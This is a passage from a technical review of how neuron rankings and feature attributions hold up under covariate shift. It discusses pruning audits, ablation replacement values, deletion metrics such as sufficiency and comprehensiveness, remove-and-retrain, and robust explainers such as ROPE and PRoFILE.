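| Model | LRP's rows | Random rows, LRP's layer counts | IG's rows | Random rows, IG's layer counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
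| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 830 | 459 | 98 | 1,301 |
| Qwen3-8B | 724 | 649 | 229 | 3,239 |

In both models, removing random rows from the same layers did less damage than removing the rows LRP selected. LRP's advantage over ordinary random removal therefore came from its choice of layers rather than rows. IG selected both layers and rows well.

The audit tests a modified version of Wanda. The original method compares each weight only with others in the same row, so it doesn't rank layers against each other. Eswar and colleagues add up the scores in each row and compare the totals across the whole model. Their version gives higher ranks to later layers, whereas LRP and IG give higher ranks to early and middle ones. Wanda's poor result may be mostly due to this comparison across layers, and a test that removed the same share of rows from every layer could show whether it is.

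The audit also reports that the rows on which LRP and IG disagree are especially informative, but its comparison uses sets of different sizes. Removing the rows in LRP's bottom 30% but not in IG's gave a perplexity of 28.0, compared with 66.1 for the combined ranking. The overlap between the two bottom sets implies that the first figure comes from removing only about 10% of all rows. Removing 10% by the combined ranking gave 16.2, so the combined ranking is probably better at equal size.

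### Changing the text

The stability figures above measure sampling noise, because going from 8 to 128 samples of WikiText-2 changes the sample size but not the input distribution. To test a covariate shift, Eswar and colleagues rescored the rows of LLaMA-3.1-8B on 128 samples of web text from C4 and compared the results with the WikiText-2 rankings. They measured perplexity on WikiText-2 in both cases.

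| Selector | Rank correlation between texts | Overlap of bottom 30% | Perplexity, scored on WikiText-2 | Perplexity, scored on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, by row | 0.9998 | 0.99 | 360,083 | 334,291 |
| Mean activation | 0.993 | 0.94 | 139,874 | 264,304 |
| IG | 0.970 | 0.77 | 97.8 | 205.5 |
| LRP and IG combined | 0.950 | 0.75 | 66.1 | 85.1 |
| LRP | 0.923 | 0.65 | 830 | 732 |

The audit has no comparison between two separate 128-sample sets of WikiText-2, which we need as a baseline to isolate the effect of the new text. If we assume that noise averages out as samples are added, we can estimate from the smaller samples that rankings from two such sets would correlate at about 0.98 for LRP and 0.99 for IG. The observed correlations of 0.923 and 0.970 are lower, so the new text probably changed both rankings.

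IG's perplexity doubled when its ranking came from web text, but it remained over a thousand times lower than Wanda's. Although IG's ranking changed between texts, it was much more useful on the other text than Wanda's stable one.

These correlations are well above the 0.62 that Liu and colleagues found between Wikipedia and newspaper text. Differences in the texts and scores may explain part of the gap, but ranking all layers together also raises the correlation. Suppose a model has two layers of equal size, and every row in one scores above every row in the other. If new text completely shuffled the order within each layer, Spearman's rho would still be about 0.75.

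Wanda's near-perfect stability follows from its formula. The score of row i is

sᵢ = Σⱼ |Wᵢⱼ| · RMS(Xⱼ),

where RMS(Xⱼ) is the root-mean-square size of input j over the calibration text. All rows of a matrix share the same inputs. If new text made every input 20% larger, every row's score would rise by 20% and their order would stay the same. Changes in individual inputs also tend to average out, because each score adds up thousands of them. And if one row's weights are all larger than another's, it ranks higher whatever the text. In the neuron version from the previous section, by contrast, each score depends on the neuron's own activation, so one neuron can move a long way when its trigger becomes more common.

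Mean activation is computed from the row's own output, but some rows produce much larger outputs than others on almost any text. These differences are bigger than the changes from one text to another, so the ranking stays the same.

An unstable ranking can still provide useful candidates. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) ranked neurons by how much they contributed to a model repeating itself. Across different loops from the same prompt, the rankings had an average correlation of only 0.06 in one model and 0.12 in another. The paper chose which neurons to edit based on full-length generations, new prompts and matched controls, not on the stability of the ranking.

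### Does zeroing a unit test its importance?

Removing neurons can cause a covariate shift inside the network. When a row's output is set to zero, later layers receive inputs unlike those in training, and the model may fail for that reason even if the row carried no useful information. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) gives the example of an internal direction whose value is always large and nearly constant, like the earlier neuron that contributed 5 + 0.1x. Zeroing it greatly harms the model's performance, but replacing it with a typical constant would do almost no harm.

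*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for this reason and repeats its main experiments with averages. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that replacing a unit with its average deletes only the information that varies across the reference data. The replacement value affects how many units look important. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), a model needed more components to perform well when the others were set to zero than when they were set to their averages. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) searches for the constant that reduces the model's performance least.

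Averages can also be unfamiliar, as *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) acknowledges. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) copies the unit's value from another input, since that value really occurs. But a realistic value can still form an unrealistic combination with the values of other units. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with two neurons whose joint activations always lie within a circle of radius r. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both allowed, but taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), outside the circle.

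An intervention that moves a network out of its usual states can produce a misleading result. In one of Grant and colleagues' small networks, an intervention changes an example's class from B to A through a unit that is inactive on every natural example of either class. This change could be mistaken for evidence that the intervention acts on the normal mechanism for A. They recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the network from its usual states and testing it in several contexts.

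Eswar and colleagues answer the objection by subtracting the perplexity after bottom removal from the perplexity after top removal. They argue that any general shock cancels out because both removals zero the same number of rows. They add that random rankings give a difference near or below zero, which suggests that zeroing alone does not create a large positive difference.

The subtraction works less well than they suggest. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a shock that adds 2 to the loss in both cases multiplies both perplexities, and their difference, by about 7.4. Subtracting the losses instead would cancel a shock that is the same in both cases. But the shock may differ, because zeroing a row with a large constant output disturbs the network more than zeroing a row whose output is already near zero. Random removal doesn't control for this, since it removes a mixture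 of both kinds of row.

The objection matters more for the failures than for the successes. Any disruption from zeroing should normally raise perplexity, so IG's perplexity of 97.8 is good evidence that the model can do without most of what the rows it ranks lowest provide. Wanda's perplexity of 360,083 is harder to interpret because some of its bottom rows may supply constants that the model could get from a fixed replacement. Repeating the audit with each row held at its average output would show how much of the increase in perplexity remains.

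Removing all the supposedly unimportant neurons at once is still a limited test of a ranking. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) argues that an output should stay the same under many partial removals of the supposedly unimportant parts, including combinations chosen to do the most harm. For example, removing both neurons in the earlier pair that cancel each other does no harm, but removing only one does.

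### Gradient rankings on longer sequences

In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) compared gradient rankings of network components with the effects of removing those components, using inputs outside the training range. Ye trained small transformers to reverse or sort lists of three to seven numbers, then tested them on lists of eight to eleven. This is a covariate shift because the correct rule stays the same. Each network has 20 components: 16 attention heads, which move information between positions, and four feed-forward blocks.

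The gradient score is the average size of the loss gradient with respect to a component's weights, adjusted for the number of weights. The removal score is the drop in accuracy when the component's output is replaced by its average. Ye calls the difference between a component's two ranks the Gradient-Causal Gap.

| Task | Correlation with removal, using averages | Correlation with removal, using zeros |
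|---|---|---|
| Reversing | 0.72 ± 0.08 | 0.73 ± 0.07 |
| Sorting | 0.27 ± 0.24 | 0.34 ± 0.22 |

The choice between zeros and averages made little difference here. The task and the training run mattered more. Among ten sorting networks, the correlation using averages ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. Ye computed both scores only on the longer lists, so the results show that a gradient ranking can be unfaithful on shifted inputs, but not that the shift caused this.

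*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a similarly weak relation. It used SHAP and integrated gradients to score the importance of 116 features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting up a network's activity. The scores correlated at only 0.26 to 0.28 with the effects of changing those features.

Depth accounts for some of the mismatch in the sorting networks, as it did for Wanda. The average gradient was more than three times as large in the second layer as in the fourth. The gradient ranked 35 heads at least six places too high, and 21 of these were in the second layer. It ranked 31 at least six places too low, and 17 of these were in the fourth.

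Ye then removed the two most overrated and the two most underrated components from each network. In the reversing task, removing the underrated pair lowered accuracy by 36.4 percentage points and removing the overrated pair lowered it by only 10.1, which fits the single-removal scores. In sorting, removing the overrated pair did more damage, lowering accuracy by 25.4 points compared with 13.9 for the underrated pair, although the losses varied widely between networks.

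Ye attributes this to redundancy, since one component can compensate for another until both are removed. In the sorting networks, removing overrated components one at a time lowered performance by an average of 3.1 points each, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8. With about 3.5 overrated heads per network, the individual losses would add up to roughly 11 points, so the joint loss was about four times their sum. Ye's figure of 14 times the expected damage compares the joint loss with the average loss from removing one component.

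Single removals can miss joint damage even without active compensation. Sun, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Brain Apoptosis*, start from the standard approximation for the change in loss when the weights change by δ:

ΔL ≈ Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ ΣᵢΣⱼ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ,

where g contains the loss's slopes and H its second derivatives. Testing each weight alone misses the terms in which i and j differ. For instance, if removing either of two units lowers a perfect prediction by c, each removal costs c² in squared error. Removing both costs (2c)² = 4c², twice the sum of the separate costs.

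In one of Ye's sorting networks, removing the overrated components one at a time raised accuracy by half a point on average, but removing them all cut it from 73% to zero. The gradient had ranked these components near the top, which looks wrong if we plan to remove only one but is useful to know if we plan to prune the whole group.

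## How evaluating explanations changes when the inputs are shifted

Researchers test rankings of input features by removal, as they do with neurons. With text, they delete the words that an attribution method ranks highest and record how the model's prediction changes. Comparing the results on familiar text with those on text from another domain may not show whether the method is still faithful there, because deleting words also changes the inputs, and the model may respond differently to damaged text in each domain.

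### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The top-ranked tokens of a text form a rationale, R. Sufficiency measures how well the rationale alone supports the prediction, and comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction suffers without it. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, use normalised versions in which higher is better for both. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted class on the full text. For the same class, p(R) is the probability on the rationale alone, p(x∖R) on the text without it, and p(0) on a blank input. Then

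Suff(R) = 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(R)),

NormSuff(R) = (Suff(R) − Suff(0)) / (1 − Suff(0)),

NormComp(R) = max(0, p(x) − p(x∖R)) / (1 − Suff(0)).

The denominator is the drop in probability when the whole text is blanked out, D = p(x) − p(0). If removing text never raises the probability, NormSuff is (p(R) − p(0))/D and NormComp is (p(x) − p(x∖R))/D. Suppose the probability is 0.95 for the full text, 0.55 for a blank input, 0.75 for the rationale R and 0.85 for the remainder x∖R. NormSuff is then 0.5 and NormComp is 0.25. Chrysostomou and Aletras average each score over rationales containing the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

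Comparing these scores across domains assumes that the model's response to text with parts deleted means the same thing in both. The denominator, D, can break this assumption on its own. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives a blank input a 0.7 probability of being positive. D is then 0.25 for a text it calls positive with probability 0.95, and 0.65 for a text it calls negative with the same probability. A deletion that lowers the predicted label's probability by 0.10 therefore scores 0.40 on the first text and 0.15 on the second. If the new domain has more negative reviews, average comprehensiveness can fall even though deletions lower the model's probabilities by as much as before.

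Input length also matters. The top 10% of tokens is about two tokens for a typical sentence in SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, and about 25 for a typical full-length review in IMDB.

### Why scores need a random baseline

Chrysostomou and Aletras ran the first study of how faithful attributions are on text from a new domain. They fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer language model, on six sets of reviews: SST, IMDB, Yelp and three categories of Amazon products. They tested each model on its own domain and, without retraining, on two others. They evaluated five attribution methods: attention weights, attention weights multiplied by their gradients ("scaled attention"), input times gradient, integrated gradients, and DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. They also ranked tokens at random.

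Faithfulness scores often rose outside the training domain, although they were expected to fall. In 60 comparisons, covering 12 pairs of domains and five methods, the published average for comprehensiveness was higher in the new domain 41 times and the average for sufficiency 21 times. However, the comprehensiveness of the random ranking also rose in 10 of the 12 pairs. Random words are no better chosen in one domain than in another, so in those pairs the model had become more sensitive to deletion in general.

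| Trained on, tested on | Score | Scaled attention | Random | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, Yelp | Sufficiency | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Yelp, SST | Sufficiency | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| SST, SST | Comprehensiveness | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| SST, IMDB | Comprehensiveness | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

When the Yelp model is applied to SST, scaled attention's sufficiency appears to improve, rising by 0.13, but the random score rises by 0.18, so the margin over random falls by more than half. In the move from SST to IMDB, the score and the margin both increase. Of the 41 increases in comprehensiveness, 20 came with a larger margin.

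Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend using an attribution method in a new domain only if it beats a random ranking there. Scaled attention did so in every test, but other methods sometimes failed. For a model trained on reviews of musical instruments and tested on reviews of pantry products, plain attention had a comprehensiveness of 0.22 and DeepLift 0.25, both below the random ranking's 0.27.

Random deletion is an imperfect baseline because it mostly removes common words such as "the", while attribution methods tend to pick rarer ones. The two kinds of deletion may therefore make inputs differ from the training data in different ways.

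These scores rank attribution methods within a domain. They do not compare feature rankings across domains, because a film review and a restaurant review contain different words and so have no common list to reorder. The closest test in the study keeps the texts fixed and compares the token rankings of two models trained on different domains. For attention weights, the rank correlation was 0.68 between models trained on SST and on IMDB, and 0.58 between models trained on SST and on Yelp. This is the reverse of a covariate shift, in which the inputs change and the model stays fixed.

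In the same test, integrated gradients gave strongly correlated rankings and DeepLift gave almost uncorrelated ones, yet DeepLift's tokens were more useful for training new classifiers. When Chrysostomou and Aletras trained classifiers on only the top 2% of tokens in each IMDB review, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy out of 100) was 87.2 with DeepLift's tokens and 59.7 with those from integrated gradients, compared with 91.1 for a model given the full reviews. Similarly, in the neuron-removal results, the most repeatable rankings were not the most faithful.

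High faithfulness scores did not guarantee that the top-ranked words were useful for training a classifier either. For the Yelp model on SST, scaled attention had the highest sufficiency and comprehensiveness of the five methods, but a classifier trained on its top-ranked words had the lowest F1 on SST, 59.3, compared with 67.2 to 69.8 for the others.

### Deletion adds a second shift

Removing features creates unfamiliar inputs even when the test data match the training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in images from ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, with the average colour. Their classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for classification had survived,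 but the original network could not use it.

Part of the 63-point difference may arise because the new networks learned to use pixels that the original one ignored, rather than because the inputs were unfamiliar. Still, a large drop after deletion is weak evidence that the deleted pixels mattered.

Testing an explanation by deleting features from shifted inputs combines two shifts, one from the new data and one from the deletion, and the two can interact. If a patch of average colour replaces the deleted part of a photograph, it might blend into one collection of photographs and stand out in another, so the same deletion could disturb the model by different amounts. Shuffling a feature also adds a second shift, and Borgonovo and colleagues argue that extrapolation errors affect all non-trivial approaches to variable importance.

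The replacement value can even change which attribution method ranks first. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 15 methods on one image classifier and finds that their order under the deletion test changes with the replacement. It proves that this happens even in linear models. Gradient times input is among the best methods if the test replaces features with zero, but the plain gradient is among the best if the test adds random noise.

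In the model f = 3x₁ + 2x₂, which feature should rank first depends on how the inputs are changed. At the input (1, 4), setting x₁ to zero changes the output by 3 and setting x₂ to zero changes it by 8, so x₂ should rank first. But adding the same amount of noise to either feature changes the output in proportion to its coefficient, 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, so x₁ should rank first under noise.

Picard and colleagues also studied insertion, which starts from a blank image and restores the most important pixels first. Insertion ranked the methods more consistently, but about 80% of its score came from images far outside the training distribution. It may be more consistent only because it gives high scores to methods that quickly make the image look normal again. Among the usual replacements for removed pixels, those that removed more information also pushed images further from the training data.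 Picard and colleagues propose generating a replacement from the model itself, which improves this trade-off without eliminating it.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most thorough remedy is Hooker and colleagues' ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They delete the top-ranked pixels from both the training and test images, train a new network, and measure its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with deleted pixels, a loss of accuracy is better evidence that the pixels were informative. By this test, three basic methods (gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) were no better than random rankings. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates did much better.

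Retraining, however, changes what the evaluation measures. In one demonstration, Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model to 16 generated features, only four of which carried information about the label. They then removed the uninformative features first, following the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but when they retrained the model, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone, showing that the ranking was bad.

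The test without retraining was still partly right. All 16 features share a source of noise, and a linear model can use the uninformative features to cancel that noise in the others. The fixed model then depends on the uninformative features, even though a new model could do without them. Retraining tests which features carry information about the label, but an auditor of a deployed model needs to know which features that model uses. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of explanation metrics, similarly notes that retraining does not directly assess the original explanation of a particular prediction.

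Redundant features can also make a faithful ranking appear to fail. In the text "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a model may rely on "great" alone. After someone masks that word and retrains, the new model can rely on "liked" and remain accurate. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) recomputes the ranking after each round of retraining, so "liked" moves up the ranking and is masked next. On a set of medical records with many redundancies, the gradient method beat random masking only in this recursive version of the test. Across eight datasets and two kinds of model, no method was consistently best. Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients and were rarely worth it.

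Both versions require a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues produced 540 modified datasets and trained five networks for each setting. Madsen and colleagues consider retraining difficult for large language models and impractical for SHAP, which is slow to compute for every example.

Under covariate shift, retraining on shortened texts from the original domain and testing on shortened texts from the new one would remove much of the shift caused by deletion while keeping the shift of interest. However, the retrained model might handle the new domain differently from the original model. Chrysostomou and Aletras did not retrain because they wanted to test existing models, unchanged, in new domains.

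The shape of the deleted region can also distort evaluations that use retraining. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that processing an attribution map can improve its score without adding any information about the model, and that the test favours blurry maps.

Several cheaper methods try to make the cut-down inputs less strange:

- *F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes the model on inputs with random parts masked, then limits the test to removing no more than the model saw masked during fine-tuning. This costs much less than repeated retraining, but it still evaluates an altered copy of the model. Fine-tuning on masked text from one domain also doesn't make masked text from another domain familiar.
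- ROAD, a method described in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), fills deleted pixels by interpolating from their surroundings and adding noise. It relies on neighbouring pixels being similar, so it works only for images.
- Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, mask parts of every token's vector at random, in proportion to the token's importance, instead of deleting whole tokens. For soft comprehensiveness, a token with a score of 0.8 would lose about 80% of its vector and one with a score of 0.1 about 10%. In their experiments, the soft scores preferred more faithful explanations more consistently than the ordinary ones did.

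Soft masking can give different scores to two explanations that rank the tokens in the same order, which is a drawback for evaluating rankings. The amount of masking depends on the sizes of the importance scores, so a random baseline should shuffle the method's own importance scores among the tokens to keep the total amount of masking about the same.

According to *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), permutation importance requires at least one more model to avoid extrapolation. That model predicts either plausible replacement values for the feature or the outcome from the other features. If it learns the relations between features from the old data, those relations may no longer hold in the new population.

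A different approach is to train a classifier that reads only the selected words, so that short extracts are its normal inputs. Chrysostomou and Aletras tested one such model, HardKuma, and found no significant loss of accuracy compared with a full-text model in 9 of 12 out-of-domain tests. But when trained on Yelp and tested on IMDB, HardKuma had an F1 score of 73.3, compared with 84.5 for the full-text model. This method also can't explain a model that is already in use.

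### Explanations that look right until the inputs change

Some explanations replace the model with a simpler version that people can study. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether such versions still match the original on new kinds of input. They trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in nested sequences such as ([]{}), with up to ten levels of nesting. The rule for matching brackets never changes, so sequences with new structures or deeper nesting are a covariate shift.

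Attention heads weight positions in the input by comparing vectors called keys and queries. Friedman and colleagues used 1,000 training sequences to find the directions that account for most of these vectors, and kept only the top few. This ranks the importance of directions by magnitude. With just four directions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar structures. On new structures, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. Directions that matter little on the training data can therefore be necessary on other data.

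The same gap appeared in models trained on Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. It was larger for predictions that need precise use of the context, such as closing a bracket or repeating an earlier name. When Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head, the original and simplified versions agreed on 75% of repeated words in Java and as few as 61% in the new languages.

Another simplification used no data and gave all of a head's attention to the highest-scoring token. It matched the original model on every bracket test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate, so a researcher relying on it would have overestimated the original's performance. A simplification can therefore be unfaithful on shifted inputs even if it does not depend on a sample, just as a ranking by weight size can be wrong even if it is stable.

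*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) trained a small network and an explainer that breaks its activity into simpler features. It then kept both fixed and gradually changed the correlations and scales of the inputs. The explainer's faithfulness gap grew steadily as the shift increased. An explainer that passes a test on slightly shifted inputs may therefore fail on inputs that are shifted further.

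People are unlikely to notice such failures by looking at the attributions. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) compared attributions for small images of clothing from a model trained on clothing with those from models trained on other data, such as handwritten digits. It measured their visual similarity with an index on which 1 means identical. The table compares attributions from the clothing model with those from the digit model.

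| Method | Visual similarity | Rank correlation of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | −0.003 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.51 |

For the first two methods, the maps looked fairly similar although the rankings had nothing in common. Some of the disagreement in rank may be noise, since many pixels in such images matter very little. Comparing two clothing models trained with different random seeds would show how much of it is noise. Guided backpropagation seems to do better, but in another experiment Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps hardly changed when they randomised the upper layers of a network. A method that ignores much of the model will produce similar maps for different models.

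Adebayo and colleagues also showed 54 people the predictions and attributions of several dog-breed classifiers, and asked whether each classifier was ready to sell. When a model was tested on breeds it had never seen, people rejected it because its labels were wrong, not because of its attributions. When labels are unavailable or hard to judge, a normal-looking attribution map could be falsely reassuring.

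Fidelity to the model and accuracy on the new data need separate tests, because an explanation can be faithful to a model that is wrong. *Faithful to What?* (2025) trained a neural network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range, and trained a linear model to imitate it. On the highest-income homes, the linear model still imitated the network well, although the network's fit to house prices had changed.

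### When faithfulness criteria disagree

Choosing a different definition of faithfulness can reverse a comparison between two explanations. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity rank some pairs of explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity measures how badly the importance scores predict changes in the output.

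A made-up review, "Truly superb, wonderful", shows how sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict. Suppose the probability of a positive label is 0.5 with no words of praise and 0.7 with "superb", "wonderful" or both. Adding "truly" to either word raises the probability to 0.9.

| Rationale | Probability with it alone | Probability without it | Better by |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.7 | 0.9 | Sufficiency |
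| truly | 0.5 | 0.7 | Comprehensiveness |

"Superb" supports the prediction by itself, but the prediction holds without that word because "wonderful" also supports it. Removing "truly" weakens the prediction, even though "truly" doesn't support it alone.

A covariate shift can move sufficiency and comprehensiveness in opposite directions by changing how repetitive the inputs are. When Chrysostomou and Aletras moved their IMDB model from full reviews to the short sentences of SST, the random ranking's sufficiency fell from 0.32 to 0.24 while its comprehensiveness rose from 0.16 to 0.27. We would expect this if short sentences contain fewer interchangeable words. The Yelp model does not fit this explanation, since the random ranking's sufficiency rose on the same sentences.

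Shanklin and colleagues sort eight criteria into three groups. The first group tests whether the scores predict changes in the output, the second whether disturbing the top features changes it, and the third whether the top features are enough to preserve it. They argue that no group is correct in general, and that the choice should depend on what the explanation claims. An auditor who wants to know whether a model depends on a suspicious feature should disturb that feature. An engineer who wants to drop the low-ranked features should check that the others are enough to preserve the output.

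The completeness test, a common check, provides no information about the ranking. It tests whether the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline prediction. Many methods guarantee this, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that they pass the test trivially. Swapping the scores of the most and least important features would leave the sum unchanged, so a method can pass on shifted inputs even when its ranking is badly wrong.

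The choice of reference group also needs a justification. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and Shanklin and colleagues describe two methods that the official guidance offers as examples. One compares the applicant with the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the other with the average of all applicants. Both averages can change when the mix of applicants changes.

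Suppose a lender's scoring rule gives an applicant 20 points for payment history and 25 for income. Compared with a group that averages 35 and 32, the applicant falls further short on payment history (15 points versus 7). Compared with a later group that averages 28 and 36, the applicant falls further short on income (11 points versus 8). The main reason for the below-average score has changed, even though the applicant and the scoring rule have not. Neither answer is wrong, as long as the lender states which group it used.

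Average faithfulness can also change when the mix of people in the inputs changes. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan et al., 2025) tested six attribution methods on five language models, partly with pairs of sentences that differed only in words such as "he" and "she". Faithfulness differed significantly between the male and female versions, even for models trained only on unbiased data. In a hypothetical case where the margin over random is 0.30 for one group and 0.10 for the other, increasing the second group from half of the inputs to 80% lowers the average margin from 0.20 to 0.14, even though neither group's margin changes.

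### A procedure for shifted inputs

The following procedure addresses most of these problems for a fixed model:

1. **Choose the criterion first.** Decide what the ranking is for, and choose a removal test that matches that use before looking at the results.
2. **State the background data and the replacement value.** Use the same ones in both domains. If a background from the new domain also makes sense, report those results separately, because they answer a different question.
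3. **Measure a random baseline in each domain.** Remove the same number of features in many random orders, and report the margin between the ranking and the random orders. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) does this within one domain. For each of 30 sales series, it measures the gap between removal in the order of importance and removal in random order, then tests whether the average gap differs from zero. With two domains, the same gaps can show whether the margin has shrunk by more than chance.
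4. **Add a same-distribution control.** Compare two samples of the original data, each as large as the new sample, to measure sampling noise. Where possible, also compare inputs of similar length, predicted class and subgroup.
5. **Report rank stability and faithfulness separately.** If the features are the same in both domains, as with the columns of a table or the neurons of a network, test three orders on the new inputs: the old ranking, a ranking computed on new data, and random orders. Use examples that did not contribute to either ranking.

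Suppose rankings from two samples of the original data have a correlation of 0.95, while the old and new rankings have a correlation of 0.70. The order has changed by more than sampling noise would explain. Suppose also that, on the new inputs, removing the top five features lowers the predicted probability by 0.10 for random orders, 0.28 for the old ranking and 0.30 for the new one. The old ranking keeps 90% of the new ranking's advantage over random, so it is still a good guide to which features matter most. If removing its top five features lowered the probability by only 0.12, it would be little better than choosing features at random.

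## Training models and explainers to keep explanations stable

Testing can show that a ranking no longer fits the new inputs, but it doesn't fix it. Some researchers keep the model fixed and build an explainer that stays faithful when the inputs shift. Others train the model so that its explanations agree across domains, or look for ways to retrain it on new data without changing its explanations much.

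### An explainer fitted to the worst shift

Some explainers fit a simple model that copies the predictions of a complex one. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, show how such a copy can fail under covariate shift. Suppose two features are perfectly correlated, the complex model predicts 1 when x₂ ≥ 0, and the explanation predicts 1 when x₁ ≥ 0. The explanation matches every prediction but uses the wrong feature. If the features become independent, and each is equally likely to be positive or negative, the explanation matches only 50% of the predictions.

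Their method, ROPE, chooses the explanation g that disagrees least with the complex model B under the worst shift in a set Δ:

min_g max_{δ∈Δ} E_{p_δ}[ℓ(g(x), B(x))], where p_δ(x) = p(x − δ).

Here ℓ measures disagreement, and p(x − δ) is the original distribution with every input moved by δ. The set Δ limits both the total movement and the movement of any one feature. The worst shift is hard to compute, so ROPE minimises an upper bound in which each input has its own worst δ. Minimising this bound also protects against small changes in correlation and spread, whereas moving every input by the same δ changes only the means.

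ROPE needs no data from the new population, because anyone can run the model on a shifted input. Lakkaraju and colleagues also prove a property that matters for feature importance. If the average worst-case error is at most ε, then a small change to one feature changes the outputs of the explanation and the model by amounts that differ by at most 2ε on average.

The ROPE experiments used bail records from two states, school records from two districts and health records from two counties. Each explanation was fitted on data from one state, district or county and tested on data from the other. The table shows fidelity, the share of inputs on which the explanation and a five-layer neural network give the same label.

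| Explanation | Bail, original → shifted | School, original → shifted | Health, original → shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, one logistic regression | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, several logistic regressions | 0.79 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.82 → 0.76 |

The single logistic regression lost the least fidelity, but on the shifted bail data it still matched the network less often than SHAP did. A small drop in fidelity is therefore a poor measure of success, because an explanation can be equally bad on both groups. The version with a separate regression for each cluster of inputs did better than LIME and SHAP on all three shifted sets. However, Lakkaraju and colleagues did not compare it with the same clustered regressions fitted without preparing for the worst shift, so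 we can't tell how much of the gain comes from that preparation.

Another of their tests comes closer to checking feature importance. They trained a logistic regression on the original bail data and explained it using the shifted data. The distance between the explanation's coefficients and the true ones was 2.69 for ROPE and 4.28 for SHAP.

### Estimating the loss without labels

*Accurate and Robust Feature Importance Estimation under Distribution Shifts* (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2020) introduces PRoFILE, which scores a feature by how much the model's loss rises when that feature is masked. Computing the loss normally requires a label, so PRoFILE trains a second network to estimate the loss from the model's internal activations. In one version, this network only has to learn which of two examples has the larger loss, so the order of its estimates can be right even if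 their sizes are wrong. In the other, its estimate has to fall within the range of losses the model produces over several runs with randomly disabled units.

They tested PRoFILE on three kinds of shift:

- synthetic data in which they changed the correlations or increased the variances
- CIFAR-10 photographs with added corruptions such as blur
- handwritten digits from USPS, for a model trained on digits from MNIST

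On the synthetic data, they masked the top 25% of features and measured how far the log-odds of the prediction fell. For example, a fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.5 is a fall of 2.2 in log-odds. Masking the features PRoFILE chose lowered the log-odds more than masking those chosen by LIME, SHAP or CXPlain, an earlier masking method. PRoFILE also did better on the corrupted photographs, except those with glass blur, where the scores were similar. They give example images for the USPS digits.

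None of these comparisons includes a random ranking, so they don't show how much of the fall comes from masking itself. The loss estimates rose steadily as the photographs became more corrupted. Thiagarajan and colleagues count this as a strength, but it also means a feature could score highly because masking it makes the input look strange.

PRoFILE also can't explain an already trained model, at least in the form tested. It trains the loss network and the model together, and the loss network's errors help set the model's weights.

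### Later methods for fixed models

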